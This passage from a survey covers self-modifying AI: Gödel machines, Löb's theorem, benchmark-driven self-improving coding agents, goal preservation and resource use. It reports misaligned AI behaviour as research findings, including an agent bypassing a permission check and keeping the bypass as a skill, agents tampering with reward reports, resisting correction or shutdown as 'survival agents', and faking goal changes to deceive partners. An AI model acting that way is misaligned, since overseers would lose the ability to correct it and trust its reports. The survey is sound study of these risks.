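The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, rather than going through all possible proofs in order of length. It gives each program *w* a share of time in proportion to a weight *P*(*w*), which is larger for shorter programs. If some program would find the proof in *f* steps, the whole search finds it in roughly *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in order of complexity because the factor 1/*P*(*w*) stays the same however hard the problem gets, but that factor can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 12 instructions long, *P*(*w*) is 10^−12, and the search takes about 10^15 steps to find a proof the program could write in 1,000. At a billion steps a second,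 that is under two weeks, but if the program is 20 instructions long, the search takes about three million years.

The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem. For some candidate program and some time *t*, it must show that

*u*(switch to the candidate at time *t*) > *u*(keep running *p*).

When the machine finds such a proof, it checks that *t* hasn't already passed, changes a single bit from 0 to 1, waits until *t* is over, and hands control to the new program. This is the only way it can start a new program. The new program may then overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

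Schmidhuber's optimality theorem has two conditions: the utility function can be written down formally, and the axioms are consistent. Any change the machine then makes by proving a target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that running the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to come up with an alternative. The argument is short. The option of keeping *p* already includes every rewrite that *p* would go on to find. If it were better to wait for one of those, the target theorem would be false, and the machine couldn't have proved it. (Strictly, this last step needs true axioms and not just consistent ones, since a consistent set of axioms can still prove false statements.)

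"Globally optimal" therefore has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem compares a change only with continuing to search using the existing software. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a change to make, so a Gödel machine could run its original program for its entire lifetime without violating the theorem. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some improvements couldn't be proved beneficial even with unlimited computing power, and that a real machine must also pass up any improvement whose proof it can't find in time.

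He expects some proofs to be easy, though, because the machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out, it is very likely worth making, whatever the exact utilities are. It may also be easier to prove something narrower than usefulness, such as that a program stays within its budget.

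Nobody has axioms from which to derive the effects of most changes to present AI systems. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps a coding agent based on a language model depends on how the model was trained and what tasks the agent is given. A tool that suits one set-up can hinder the agent in another.

### Löb's theorem and the successor's judgement

Schmidhuber notes that the proof of a target theorem covers all the later rewrites that a change leads to, because the utility includes their effects. This is a great attraction of the design, but it creates a difficulty when the successor will also approve changes by proof. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

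Let *T* be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement *P*, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*.

To see why, suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that means "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". We now reason inside *T*. If *T* proves *S*, then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, so it proves *P*. By our supposition, *P* is then true. We have shown that if *T* proves *S*, then *P*, which is *S* itself, so *T* proves *S*. *T* can also prove that this proof exists, and *P* follows. If *T* proved "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every *P*, it could therefore prove any statement, including 0 = 1.

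Suppose the chess robot from the earlier sections is considering a successor that will rewrite its own code only after proving in *T* that the rewrite won't reduce its wins. The robot can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will follow this rule. It therefore knows that if the successor makes a rewrite, *T* proves the rewrite harmless. But the robot needs to know that the rewrite *is* harmless, so it must also prove that if *T* proves the rewrite harmless, it is harmless. A robot that also reasons in *T* can prove this only for rewrites it can already prove harmless by itself. It would have to check each of the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor to find rewrites the robot couldn't have thought of.

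One partial remedy is to give the successor weaker axioms. Adding to *T* the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true gives a stronger system, *T*₁, and repeating the step gives *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on. A robot that reasons in *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉. But each generation loses a level, and after ten generations the robot's descendant is back at *T*, where it has the original problem. The remedy also requires every new version to be a weaker reasoner than the last, which is odd for self-improvement.

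Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system of beliefs can be accurate about its own probabilities to within any margin of error greater than zero. Their proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute such beliefs.

Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares pointed out that the requirement can also be too loose. For example, a system might have to press a button once, on any day it chooses. Each day's version reasons that the next day's version will either press the button or make sure that a later one does, so it sees no harm in waiting, and no version ever presses it. A good solution has to permit ordinary successors and prevent this endless delay, and the solutions they discussed were only partial.

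The obstacle applies only to some rewrites. If a rewrite speeds up a subroutine without changing its output, the robot can check that change directly, without any general claim about the reliability of *T*. The obstacle arises when a system hands over its judgement, which a system that improves itself for long enough would presumably have reason to do. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds in such cases, but the machine may be able to prove few target theorems.

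### Approval by testing

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, write and run code. The system changes only that software, such as the agent's tools and the order in which it works, and leaves the model fixed.

The system begins with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It is more likely to pick agents that scored high on a benchmark or have produced few working children, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes the benchmark. The system adds the copy to the archive if it runs and can still edit code,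 and otherwise discards it.

A change can enter the archive even if it lowers the score, though the agent is then less likely to become a parent. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a system that keeps only immediate improvements can get stuck, like the chess robot that tested extra processors one at a time and never reached the fifth.

Over 80 iterations, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested two restricted versions, and both did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and in the other, each change had to build on the latest version. The first version's lower score suggests that the agents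 in the full system were getting better at improving agents, not just collecting useful features.

Testing is expensive, so each new agent first attempts only ten tasks, and the system tests the stronger ones further. This saves money but makes the scores noisier. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 60 tasks, and all have a 50% chance of solving any task. If their results are independent, the best score will typically be about 65%, which would look like a 15-point improvement over the true starting point even though no agent had improved. Luck alone probably can't explain a 30-point rise on SWE-bench, but it could explain many of the smaller steps that lead to such a rise.

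HGM, a later system that builds on this one, rates a possible parent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. This gives a better indication of where a change leads, which is what should matter in self-improvement. Say agent A solves 6 tasks out of 10 and its descendants solve 10 out of 40, while agent B solves 5 out of 10 and its descendants solve 30 out of 40. A's own score is higher, but B's family has solved 35 tasks out of 50, against 16 for A's. HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its family's success rate and picks the agent with the highest draw, so it will nearly always choose B.

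*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but changes the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. In the earlier systems, the agent works from the log of one failed task, which isn't enough to tell whether the agent has a general fault or the task was unusual. The new system can also show the agent logs from more than one task, or a log of the same task from an agent on another branch of the family tree.

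Liu and colleagues explain the advantage of comparing failures with a simple model. An agent is a row of switches, each set rightly or wrongly, and a task succeeds only if all the switches it depends on are right. If a failed task depends on five switches and one is wrong, a random guess finds the wrong one with probability 1/5. If a second failed task shares two of those switches, and the same fault caused both failures, the wrong switch must be one of those two, so the probability rises to 1/2. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in this model, but only by assuming that the comparisons are sound. If the two failures had different causes, the comparison would direct the agent to switches that were already right.

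This method raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model itself. (These figures aren't comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, which came from an older model.) DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% when Liu and colleagues put the same software around it, so at least some of the changes weren't just adjustments to Qwen's quirks.

All these systems select for whatever the test measures. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, saves the method as a reusable skill and earns a high score for finishing its tasks. If the test counts only finished tasks, the bypass counts as an improvement and later versions will inherit it. A security check in the selection rule would keep it out, but only if someone thought to add one.

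The problem gets worse if the system can also change the test. A system that revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has already approved may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots, an effect Gong and colleagues call evaluator drift. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this because its agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Schmidhuber's machine has no such restriction. Most of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed keep the evaluator fixed and have people audit the results.

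### Approval under a capacity limit

Even with a sound test, a system can go wrong if it changes itself so freely that it can no longer learn much from its data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use the theory of learning from examples to work out when this happens.

In that theory, a learner sees *m* labelled examples and picks a rule for labelling new ones from a set of rules called its hypothesis class. The class is "distribution-free PAC learnable" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if there is some number of examples after which the learner will very probably pick a rule almost as good as the best in the class. This number may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the probability distribution the examples are drawn from. A classic result is that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its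 VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's capacity, is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

A self-modifying learner can change the class as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues therefore consider all the classes the system could reach by its own approval rule, and combine the rules in them into one large set, *G*. Their theorem is that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite number *K* such that

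VC(*G*) ≤ *K*.

The proof applies the classic result to *G*. Limiting the capacity of each class separately isn't enough. A class that contains one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that could move to any such class would have unlimited capacity overall.

Their example is a learner that labels points between −1 and 1 as plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*. Such a polynomial can cross zero at most *d* times. With *d* = 1 it is a straight line, which can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because that would take two crossings. In general the learner can label *d* + 1 points in every way but not *d* + 2, so its VC dimension is *d* + 1.

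Suppose the learner has 20 examples whose labels are coin flips, so no rule can predict new labels correctly more than half the time. A polynomial of degree 19 can still fit all 20 examples perfectly, so a system that raises the degree *d* whenever this improves the fit will reduce its measured error to zero while its true error stays at 50%. Changing how the system searches for a polynomial doesn't change the VC dimension, because the same polynomials remain available. Capping *d* at 9 keeps VC(*G*) to at most 10, so the guarantee holds, but if *d* can grow without limit, no number of examples is enough.

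Wang and colleagues prove that a system would let its capacity grow without limit if it can always add capacity without worsening its fit and its utility function includes a bonus for capacity itself. This is a strong condition, since a system that valued only the fit to its 20 examples would gain nothing beyond degree 19. The theorem therefore identifies a limit that self-modification must not exceed, but showing that a system will exceed it takes further assumptions.

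To stay on the right side of the line, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. A change must pass both:

- **Validation:** on a separate set of examples, the new rule's error is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new class lies inside a family of rules, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most *K*(*m*), a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

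Here τ is the smallest true improvement worth having, and ε is the most that any measured error in the family is likely to differ from the true error. The margin includes 2ε because the old rule's measured error may be too high by ε and the new rule's too low by ε. For *n* validation examples and a probability δ of being wrong, ε is proportional to √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*). If *K* = 10, δ = 5%, *n* = 10,000 and the constant of proportionality is 1, ε is 3.6 percentage points. With τ at one point, the new rule's measured error must then be at least 8.2 points lower than the old rule's.

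With 95% probability, every change that passes the test is then a true improvement of at least one point. This holds however many changes the system tries, because ε covers all the rules in the family at once. A contest between 80 agents has no such protection against luck. Since each change must reduce the error by at least one point, a system that starts with an error of 30% can accept at most 20 changes if the best rule in the family has an error of 10%. However, the test will usually reject a true improvement of five points, and halving ε requires four times as much validation data.

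All this rests on several assumptions:

- The training and validation examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the two sets are independent of each other.
- The measure of error has an upper bound.
- Within each class, the learner picks the rule with the lowest training error, or close to it.
- The designers choose the family, the cap and the margins before looking at the validation data.
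- The system runs on an ordinary computer, and running time doesn't matter.
- For the most part, the system makes one kind of change at a time, such as to its learning algorithm or to its architecture. If it combines several kinds, the cap has to cover everything it could reach by combining them.

A working coding agent would break the first assumption almost immediately, because its tasks change over time and its actions affect what it sees next. A system that loses the guarantee may still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts, and that nobody yet has a good way to calculate a cap for a realistic agent that changes in several ways at once. I think the theorem is a strong reason to distrust a long run of small gains on the same test, but much weaker evidence that any particular system will stop learning.

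The gates also have to stay in place, because a system that could raise its utility by loosening the cap would have a reason to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. The last option could run into Löb's theorem again if the new gates approve changes by proof and the old gates have to verify that those proofs can be trusted.

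### New code and outside resources

A self-modifying system may improve because of its new code or because of something outside it, such as a database or a more capable model that it consults. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) separates these two sources by asking which questions a system could answer with unlimited time and memory.

Let *A* be the source of answers a system starts with, and let C(*A*) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can solve for every input. Lu proves that any problem a self-revising system solves using only *A* is already in C(*A*), because a single fixed program can simulate the whole process, including every rewrite of the part that does the rewriting. For example, no amount of self-revision will let the system decide, for every program with access to *A*, whether that program eventually halts.

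If the system also consults an outside source *E*, the limit becomes what programs can solve with *A* and *E* together, which may be more than they can solve with *A* alone. An agent that only passes each question to *E* gets all of *E*'s answers without changing its code. But a fixed file of training answers doesn't extend the limit, because a programmer could have included the file in the original program.

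This limit has little bearing on practical performance, and Lu says explicitly that the theorem puts no ceiling on useful gains. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could in principle search the entire game, so every improvement the chess robot could make to its play lies within the class it started in. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table. It gets faster on an ever wider range of inputs, but C(*A*) never changes. The theorem is useful for identifying where a gain came from, because if a system has learned from a teacher, you can't credit the result to its new code alone.

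A system that learns from a teacher also has to decide when it can do without one, and passing tests may not be enough to show that it can. In one of Lu's examples, the system has to discover a hidden rule that looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1s. The system asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. The rule might use the last two digits, or only the third from the end. Both possibilities fit all three answers but give different results for 1. Asking about 6 didn't help, because the first two answers already determined the third. If the system had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule for every number and could have safely dropped the teacher.

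The system could be sure of this only because it knew in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract that kind of knowledge from arbitrary code. In experiments on similar problems, one system dropped its teacher once its own predictions stopped changing. Under one set of conditions, it did so too early in 193 of 600 trials, with an error rate above the 2% target.

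Lu also tested whether a system benefits from revising the program that chooses its questions. Partway through the test, the most common kinds of input changed. From then on, the self-revising program's answers settled an average of 50% of inputs while it was still learning, against 9% for a program that never changed. But a simple fixed method, which always asked the question that looked most informative on the current sample, reached 53% and examined 65 times fewer samples. Before the inputs changed, the self-revising program had accepted edits that raised its score on the samples without settling any more inputs overall.

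## Whether goals survive self-modification

A proof or a test can show that a change serves the system's goal, but a system that can rewrite its code may also be able to rewrite the goal. Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would normally choose not to, just as the chess robot has a reason not to start valuing checkers. Schmidhuber reached the same conclusion about his Gödel machine, which can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful as measured by the current one.

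This goal-preservation argument has three premises:

1. The system foresees how a change would affect what happens later.
2. It judges those effects by its present utility function.
3. It expects its successor to act on the new utility function.

Some common learning algorithms don't meet the conditions for goals to survive self-modification. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives examples from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Model-free agents learn which actions have led to reward without predicting what will happen next, so they have no predicted outcomes to evaluate. Q-learning values each action as if the system will make the best possible choices afterwards, even if the action would change the system so that it chooses badly. The goal must also give the system no reason to replace it, which is harder to guarantee when the system learns its goal from data.

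### Three ways to judge a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument. At each step, their agent acts and picks the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will use next. It can make any change at any time. This overstates what a real system could do, but if such an agent has no reason to make a harmful change, neither does one with fewer options.

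Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor γ < 1 for each step into the future. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the chess robot plays two games, with γ = 0.9, and has a 60% chance of winning each if it plays properly. During the first game it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. This wouldn't affect the first game, but in the second the robot would have no reason to look for good moves, and its chance of winning would drop to 5%. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which value this offer differently:

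| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy (the result is the same) | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 1.14 | 0.645 |

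Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 to each robot. The hedonistic robot scores both games with the new function, so it values switching at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The ignorant robot assumes it will still play properly after switching, so it values both options equally. Only the realistic robot foresees that it would stop playing properly in the second game, so it values switching at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.645.

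Everitt and colleagues describe a hedonistic chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently. It then only needs to prevent anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, it becomes a "survival agent", whose only goal is to stay in operation and which could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no such goal, but it may damage itself by accident because it doesn't account for how changes to its circuits will affect its later choices.

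The main theorem shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives that observation some chance of occurring, switching has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent won't do it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

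The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the robot without altering its moves. A later policy may also contain bad instructions for situations the agent will never reach. Everitt and colleagues admit that part of the result is nearly tautological, since an agent that correctly maximises its original utility will do well by that measure. The comparison is the useful part because it shows how a small difference in the definition of value can produce an agent that discards its goal.

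Hibbard (2011) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He showed that an agent never changes its policy if it has a constant discount factor, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement. The strict-improvement requirement matters because it would also make the ignorant robot keep its goal, since the robot's two options tie at 1.14. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement and show that a realistic agent stays safe however it breaks ties.

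In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) also assumes that the agent has enough computing power to calculate all these values. He explains why an agent that protects its utility function would still revise its beliefs. The agent can't use its present predictions to show that different ones would be more accurate, so it has to compare both with what has already happened. This comparison is part of ordinary learning and doesn't require a decision to self-modify.

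### What a stable goal leaves open

An agent can keep its utility function and still cheat. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the robot tampering with the chess program to make it report a win after every game. Those false reports would satisfy a utility function that counts reported wins.

Hibbard's answer is to define utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, not its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point when its last action matches the state of a switch, which a coin flip resets every fourth step. An agent that watches the switch can predict its state on three steps out of four and guess on the other, so it scores 87.5% of the time. If it feeds itself false readings instead, it scores only 50% of the time, so it has a reason to keep watching. This works only if the designers' description of the switch identifies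 the right part of the agent's learned model, which would be much harder for a goal like human health.

A stable goal is also a problem if the designers meant it to change. Suppose they start the robot on chess and plan to replace its goal with whatever game its owner turns out to prefer. The replacement can only reduce its wins at chess, which are what its present utility function values, so a realistic robot has a reason to disable the mechanism that learns the owner's preference. It has a similar reason to stop exploring if its designers make it try unpromising moves in order to learn. For the same reason, it resists people who want to correct a mistake in its goal.

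One way to protect learning is to put it inside the goal. Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a set of possible utility functions and letting the evidence in its history *h* decide how much weight each one gets. Hibbard notes that the weighted sum,

*u*′(*h*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*),

is itself one utility function, which never changes. A robot that has always valued winning at the owner's favourite game has a reason to find out which game that is. Its designers would still have to specify correctly what counts as evidence.

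### How small errors grow

The realistic agent always picks the best action, which no real system can do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and examined four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An ε-optimiser chooses actions whose expected total utility is within ε of the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
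- An ε-ignorant agent has beliefs that are off by up to ε, so it may put the chance of an event at 1% when the true chance is 1% + ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

Only the ε-optimiser can get worse over time by modifying itself. The others make the best choices they can given slightly wrong knowledge, and they won't approve a successor that they would expect to do worse based on that knowledge. Their losses don't grow but can be very large from the start.

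If γ = 0.99, the most an agent can get is 100, and a misaligned agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is only 2 if ε = 0.01. Suppose the robot wins every game, but before each game it has to choose between two power supplies. One never fails, and the other destroys the robot 2% of the time. If the robot believes that both fail 1% of the time, its beliefs are off by just one percentage point, yet it may pick the bad supply every time and lose about two-thirds of its expected total.

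Impatience can be worse. If the robot uses a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers winning seven games and then losing forever (which it values at 5.2) to losing seven and then winning forever (4.8). If the correct factor is 0.99, that choice gives up 86 of a possible 100 in value. The robot would make the same mistake if it couldn't modify itself at all.

For an ε-optimiser, Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss from step *t* onwards is at most

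min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

At the first step, the agent discounts a loss of δ at step *t* to γ^(*t*−1) × δ. Since the agent is within ε of the best at the start, this discounted loss can't exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(*t*−1). The other term in the bound is the largest possible loss.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It is 0.1 at step 23 and 1.03 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, the most the agent could still gain.

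This can happen under a simple plan. Suppose the robot can win every game, and it considers adopting a series of successors that play properly for 66 games and then deliberately lose every game after that. Measured from the start, those defeats reduce its expected total by 0.9^66/0.1, or about 0.0096. This is within the permitted error of 0.01, so the robot may accept the plan.

A program that never changes its code could also contain this plan. Self-modification matters because it can remove the procedure that would have stopped the plan. If the robot still chose each move to within 0.01 of the best, it wouldn't throw game 67, but by then it has handed control to a successor that doesn't meet this standard. Requiring every successor to come within ε of the best when it takes over would limit the loss to ε, provided someone could check that the successor met the requirement.

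How much the result matters depends on why the future is discounted. If people really care that little about game 67, the robot has lost almost nothing. But designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and in that case Tětek and colleagues consider the deterioration a serious problem. They stress that this is a worst case and that their agents may do better. Discounting the future less slows the decline. At γ = 0.99, with ε still 0.01, the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

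If ε is zero, the bound reduces to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, though Tětek and colleagues say this version holds only with probability 1, not in every possible history. The difference should disappear if the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, an assumption that appears in both papers.

### When a new goal serves the old one

All these results assume that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's modifications. That assumption fails if people or other AI systems can see what the agent values and treat it accordingly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI may then achieve more of its old goal by adopting a new one.

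An AI may serve its current goal best by changing that goal if others respond to the goal itself. This can look like a contradiction because, if only behaviour mattered, the AI could adopt whatever behaviour served the goal better and keep the goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you really change your values. The scanner would detect pretending, so changing your values is the best choice by the values you have now.

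Promises are a more ordinary case. Suppose Alice can lend the chess robot hardware that would bring it 50 extra wins, in return for work that would take up playing time worth 20 wins. Once the robot has used the hardware, it has no reason to do the work. Alice can see this, so she doesn't lend it. If the robot visibly adds a penalty of 30 wins for breaking its word to its utility function, it will do the work and Alice can trust it. The robot ends up 30 wins ahead by its original utility function.

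Omohundro suggested that a system might add a taste for revenge to its utility function, because a believable threat of damaging retaliation could deter an attack. In bargaining over $100, an agent that would find anything under $80 unbearable can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, though two such agents would get nothing. Blackmailers would likewise have little reason to target an AI that would suffer greatly from giving in. But the AI would have to define blackmail carefully, or it might mistake ordinary trade for blackmail and refuse to pay for a coffee that the barista won't give away.

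The best change depends on whom the AI expects to meet. An AI that can never lie can't hide a weakness by staying silent. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. It would announce that the castle was strong if it could, so an attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and destroy the castle. If the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and, being uncertain, only raids the fields. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average by being perfectly honest and 10 by being a known liar.

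Extreme poverty could also justify a change, even with nobody watching. Omohundro allows for a system so short of resources that storing its utility function takes up a substantial share of them. For example, if part of the chess robot's goal concerns a kind of game it will almost certainly never play, deleting that part might free enough memory for a few more wins elsewhere. This exception seems unlikely to matter for a powerful AI, since it applies only when memory is very scarce. (Omohundro's remaining exception is a system whose goal is partly about the form of its own utility function.)

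In all these cases the AI uses its old utility function to decide whether to change, but it may use a different one for its next decision. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared values, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser accepted each change willingly and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

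The AI could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was worse by its original goal, but this would have made it a less trustworthy ally. Potential partners would already have reason to suspect it, because the AI often does best by faking a change of goal or hiding a program that later restores the old one. The strategy therefore depends on whether others can verify what the AI values.

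Miller and colleagues reject only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The strong version says that this holds in every environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to change its goal to please anyone, but one among several powerful agents would probably make some changes. Under fierce competition, the survivors might end up with nearly identical goals suited to survival. This gives people little comfort, because the strongest AI, which they'd have most reason to fear, would be the least likely to compromise.

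### An AI with its own control problem

An AI that can't be sure its successor will share its goal might decide not to build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) develops this idea with a model from economics called a "jungle economy", in which every agent has a level of strength and can take everything a weaker agent owns. An AI that always wants more paperclips would take all the resources if it were stronger than any human, but it starts with a strength of zero and first has to acquire that power.

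Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. An AI built to make paperclips then faces the same control problem as the people who built it. The power-seeking AI would have different interests, want more resources than the paperclip maker controls, and be strong enough to take them. Gans proves that the paperclip maker would never switch it on, because it would end up with no paperclips. The paperclip maker would still build AIs for research, since research AIs have no power of their own and would avoid building a power-seeking AI for the same reason.

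If this is right, a paperclip maximiser would stay weak and get its resources by trade. Gans says that its existence then couldn't make people worse off. His result is about gaining power, so it doesn't rule out a lot of self-improvement through research.

The proof assumes that the AI gains nothing from its offspring. Suppose the AI can make 1,000 paperclips with what it has, or a billion if it builds a powerful offspring that stays loyal. If a disloyal offspring would mean no paperclips, building one has the higher expected value whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a million. People would refuse such odds because they have so much else to lose, but an AI that values only the number of paperclips would accept them, even with only a small chance of solving the control problem.

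Gans doubts that the AI could get its offspring to gather resources, hand them over and stop, because the offspring could never be certain that its job was done. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it might keep accumulating power with resources that its parent wanted for paperclips. This shows a conflict of interest, but it doesn't follow that the parent would get nothing.

People find it hard to write their values in code, but a paperclip maximiser with an explicit utility function can copy that function into its offspring. If the offspring also values paperclips, no matter who makes them, the parent loses nothing when the offspring takes over. Gans's assumption about specialised goals rules out this solution. A copied goal could still cause conflict if it refers to its owner, as it would if each chess robot cared only about the games it won itself. An AI whose goal came from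 training may have no separate piece of code to copy, so it could face much the same difficulty as its makers.

Another problem with the model is that Gans's result needs something like secure property rights for the AI, which the law of the jungle doesn't provide. A powerless AI keeps its resources only as long as nobody stronger wants them. If people would take them anyway, staying weak also leads to no paperclips, and the AI has nothing to lose by building a powerful offspring.

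Gans also acknowledges that his argument may fail for an AI that improves itself directly instead of creating a separate one. He says his paper can't answer whether the old version can commit the new one to its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that an ideal realistic agent can do this. But a real system might not be able to predict what a more capable version would do, or might run into the Löbian obstacle when trying to prove that its successor was safe. It would then have the reason for restraint that Gans describes, unless the expected gain justified the risk.

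## How an optimiser uses up a fixed supply of resources

An AI that decides against building a successor, like Gans's paperclip maker, must still choose what to do with the resources it has. Omohundro expects an optimiser to use all of them. Whether it does depends on its goal and on what it would lose by using them. Self-modification changes how much a system gets out of each unit of a resource, which can raise or lower its consumption.

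### Why more is never worse

Let *V*(*R*) be the highest expected utility a system can reach with a supply of *R* units. As with computing power, a system with a larger supply can leave the excess idle and follow the same plan as before, so

*V*(*R*′) ≥ *V*(*R*) whenever *R*′ > *R*.

This inequality assumes that idle units cost nothing, which economists call free disposal. This assumption fails if the chess robot has to pay rent on a warehouse full of spare processors. The inequality also applies only to the best available plan, which a real system may not find. A robot that searches its entire memory before each move might start losing games on time after a memory upgrade, even though a better program would ignore the new memory.

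When a system gets more of a resource, some of its parts can end up with less, even though the system as a whole does better. Suppose the robot has 10 gigabytes of memory and fills them with opening moves. With 20 gigabytes, it could win more games by filling all the space with a table of endgames instead, which would leave no memory for opening moves.

None of this shows that the system will use everything it has. The inequality holds just as well if *V* is flat, as it was for the robot that needed only one win and already had it. An optimiser is sure to use its whole supply if and only if any smaller supply would leave it worse off:

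*V*(*r*) < *V*(*R*) for every *r* < *R*.

To see why this is enough, suppose the best plan for *R* units used only *r* of them. The system could carry out the same plan with only *r* units, so *V*(*r*) would be at least as high as *V*(*R*), which contradicts the condition. Conversely, if a smaller supply were just as good, the system could follow the plan for that supply and leave the rest unused.

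Omohundro relies on this stricter condition when he argues that having more resources helps with almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more cautious claim that additional resources could become instrumentally valuable, depending on the system and its constraints.

### The resource balance principle

A system with several uses for a resource has to divide it among them. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, starts with two programs that share a fixed amount of space *S* on a computer. A program can usually run faster with more space, because it can store answers instead of working them out again. In the extreme case, it becomes an enormous lookup table. With less space, it may have to keep unpacking compressed code, which slows it down. Each extra unit of space usually saves less time than the one before.

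Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the average running times of the two programs. If the first program gets *s*₁ units of space, the total running time is *T*₁(*s*₁) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*₁). Setting the derivative to zero gives

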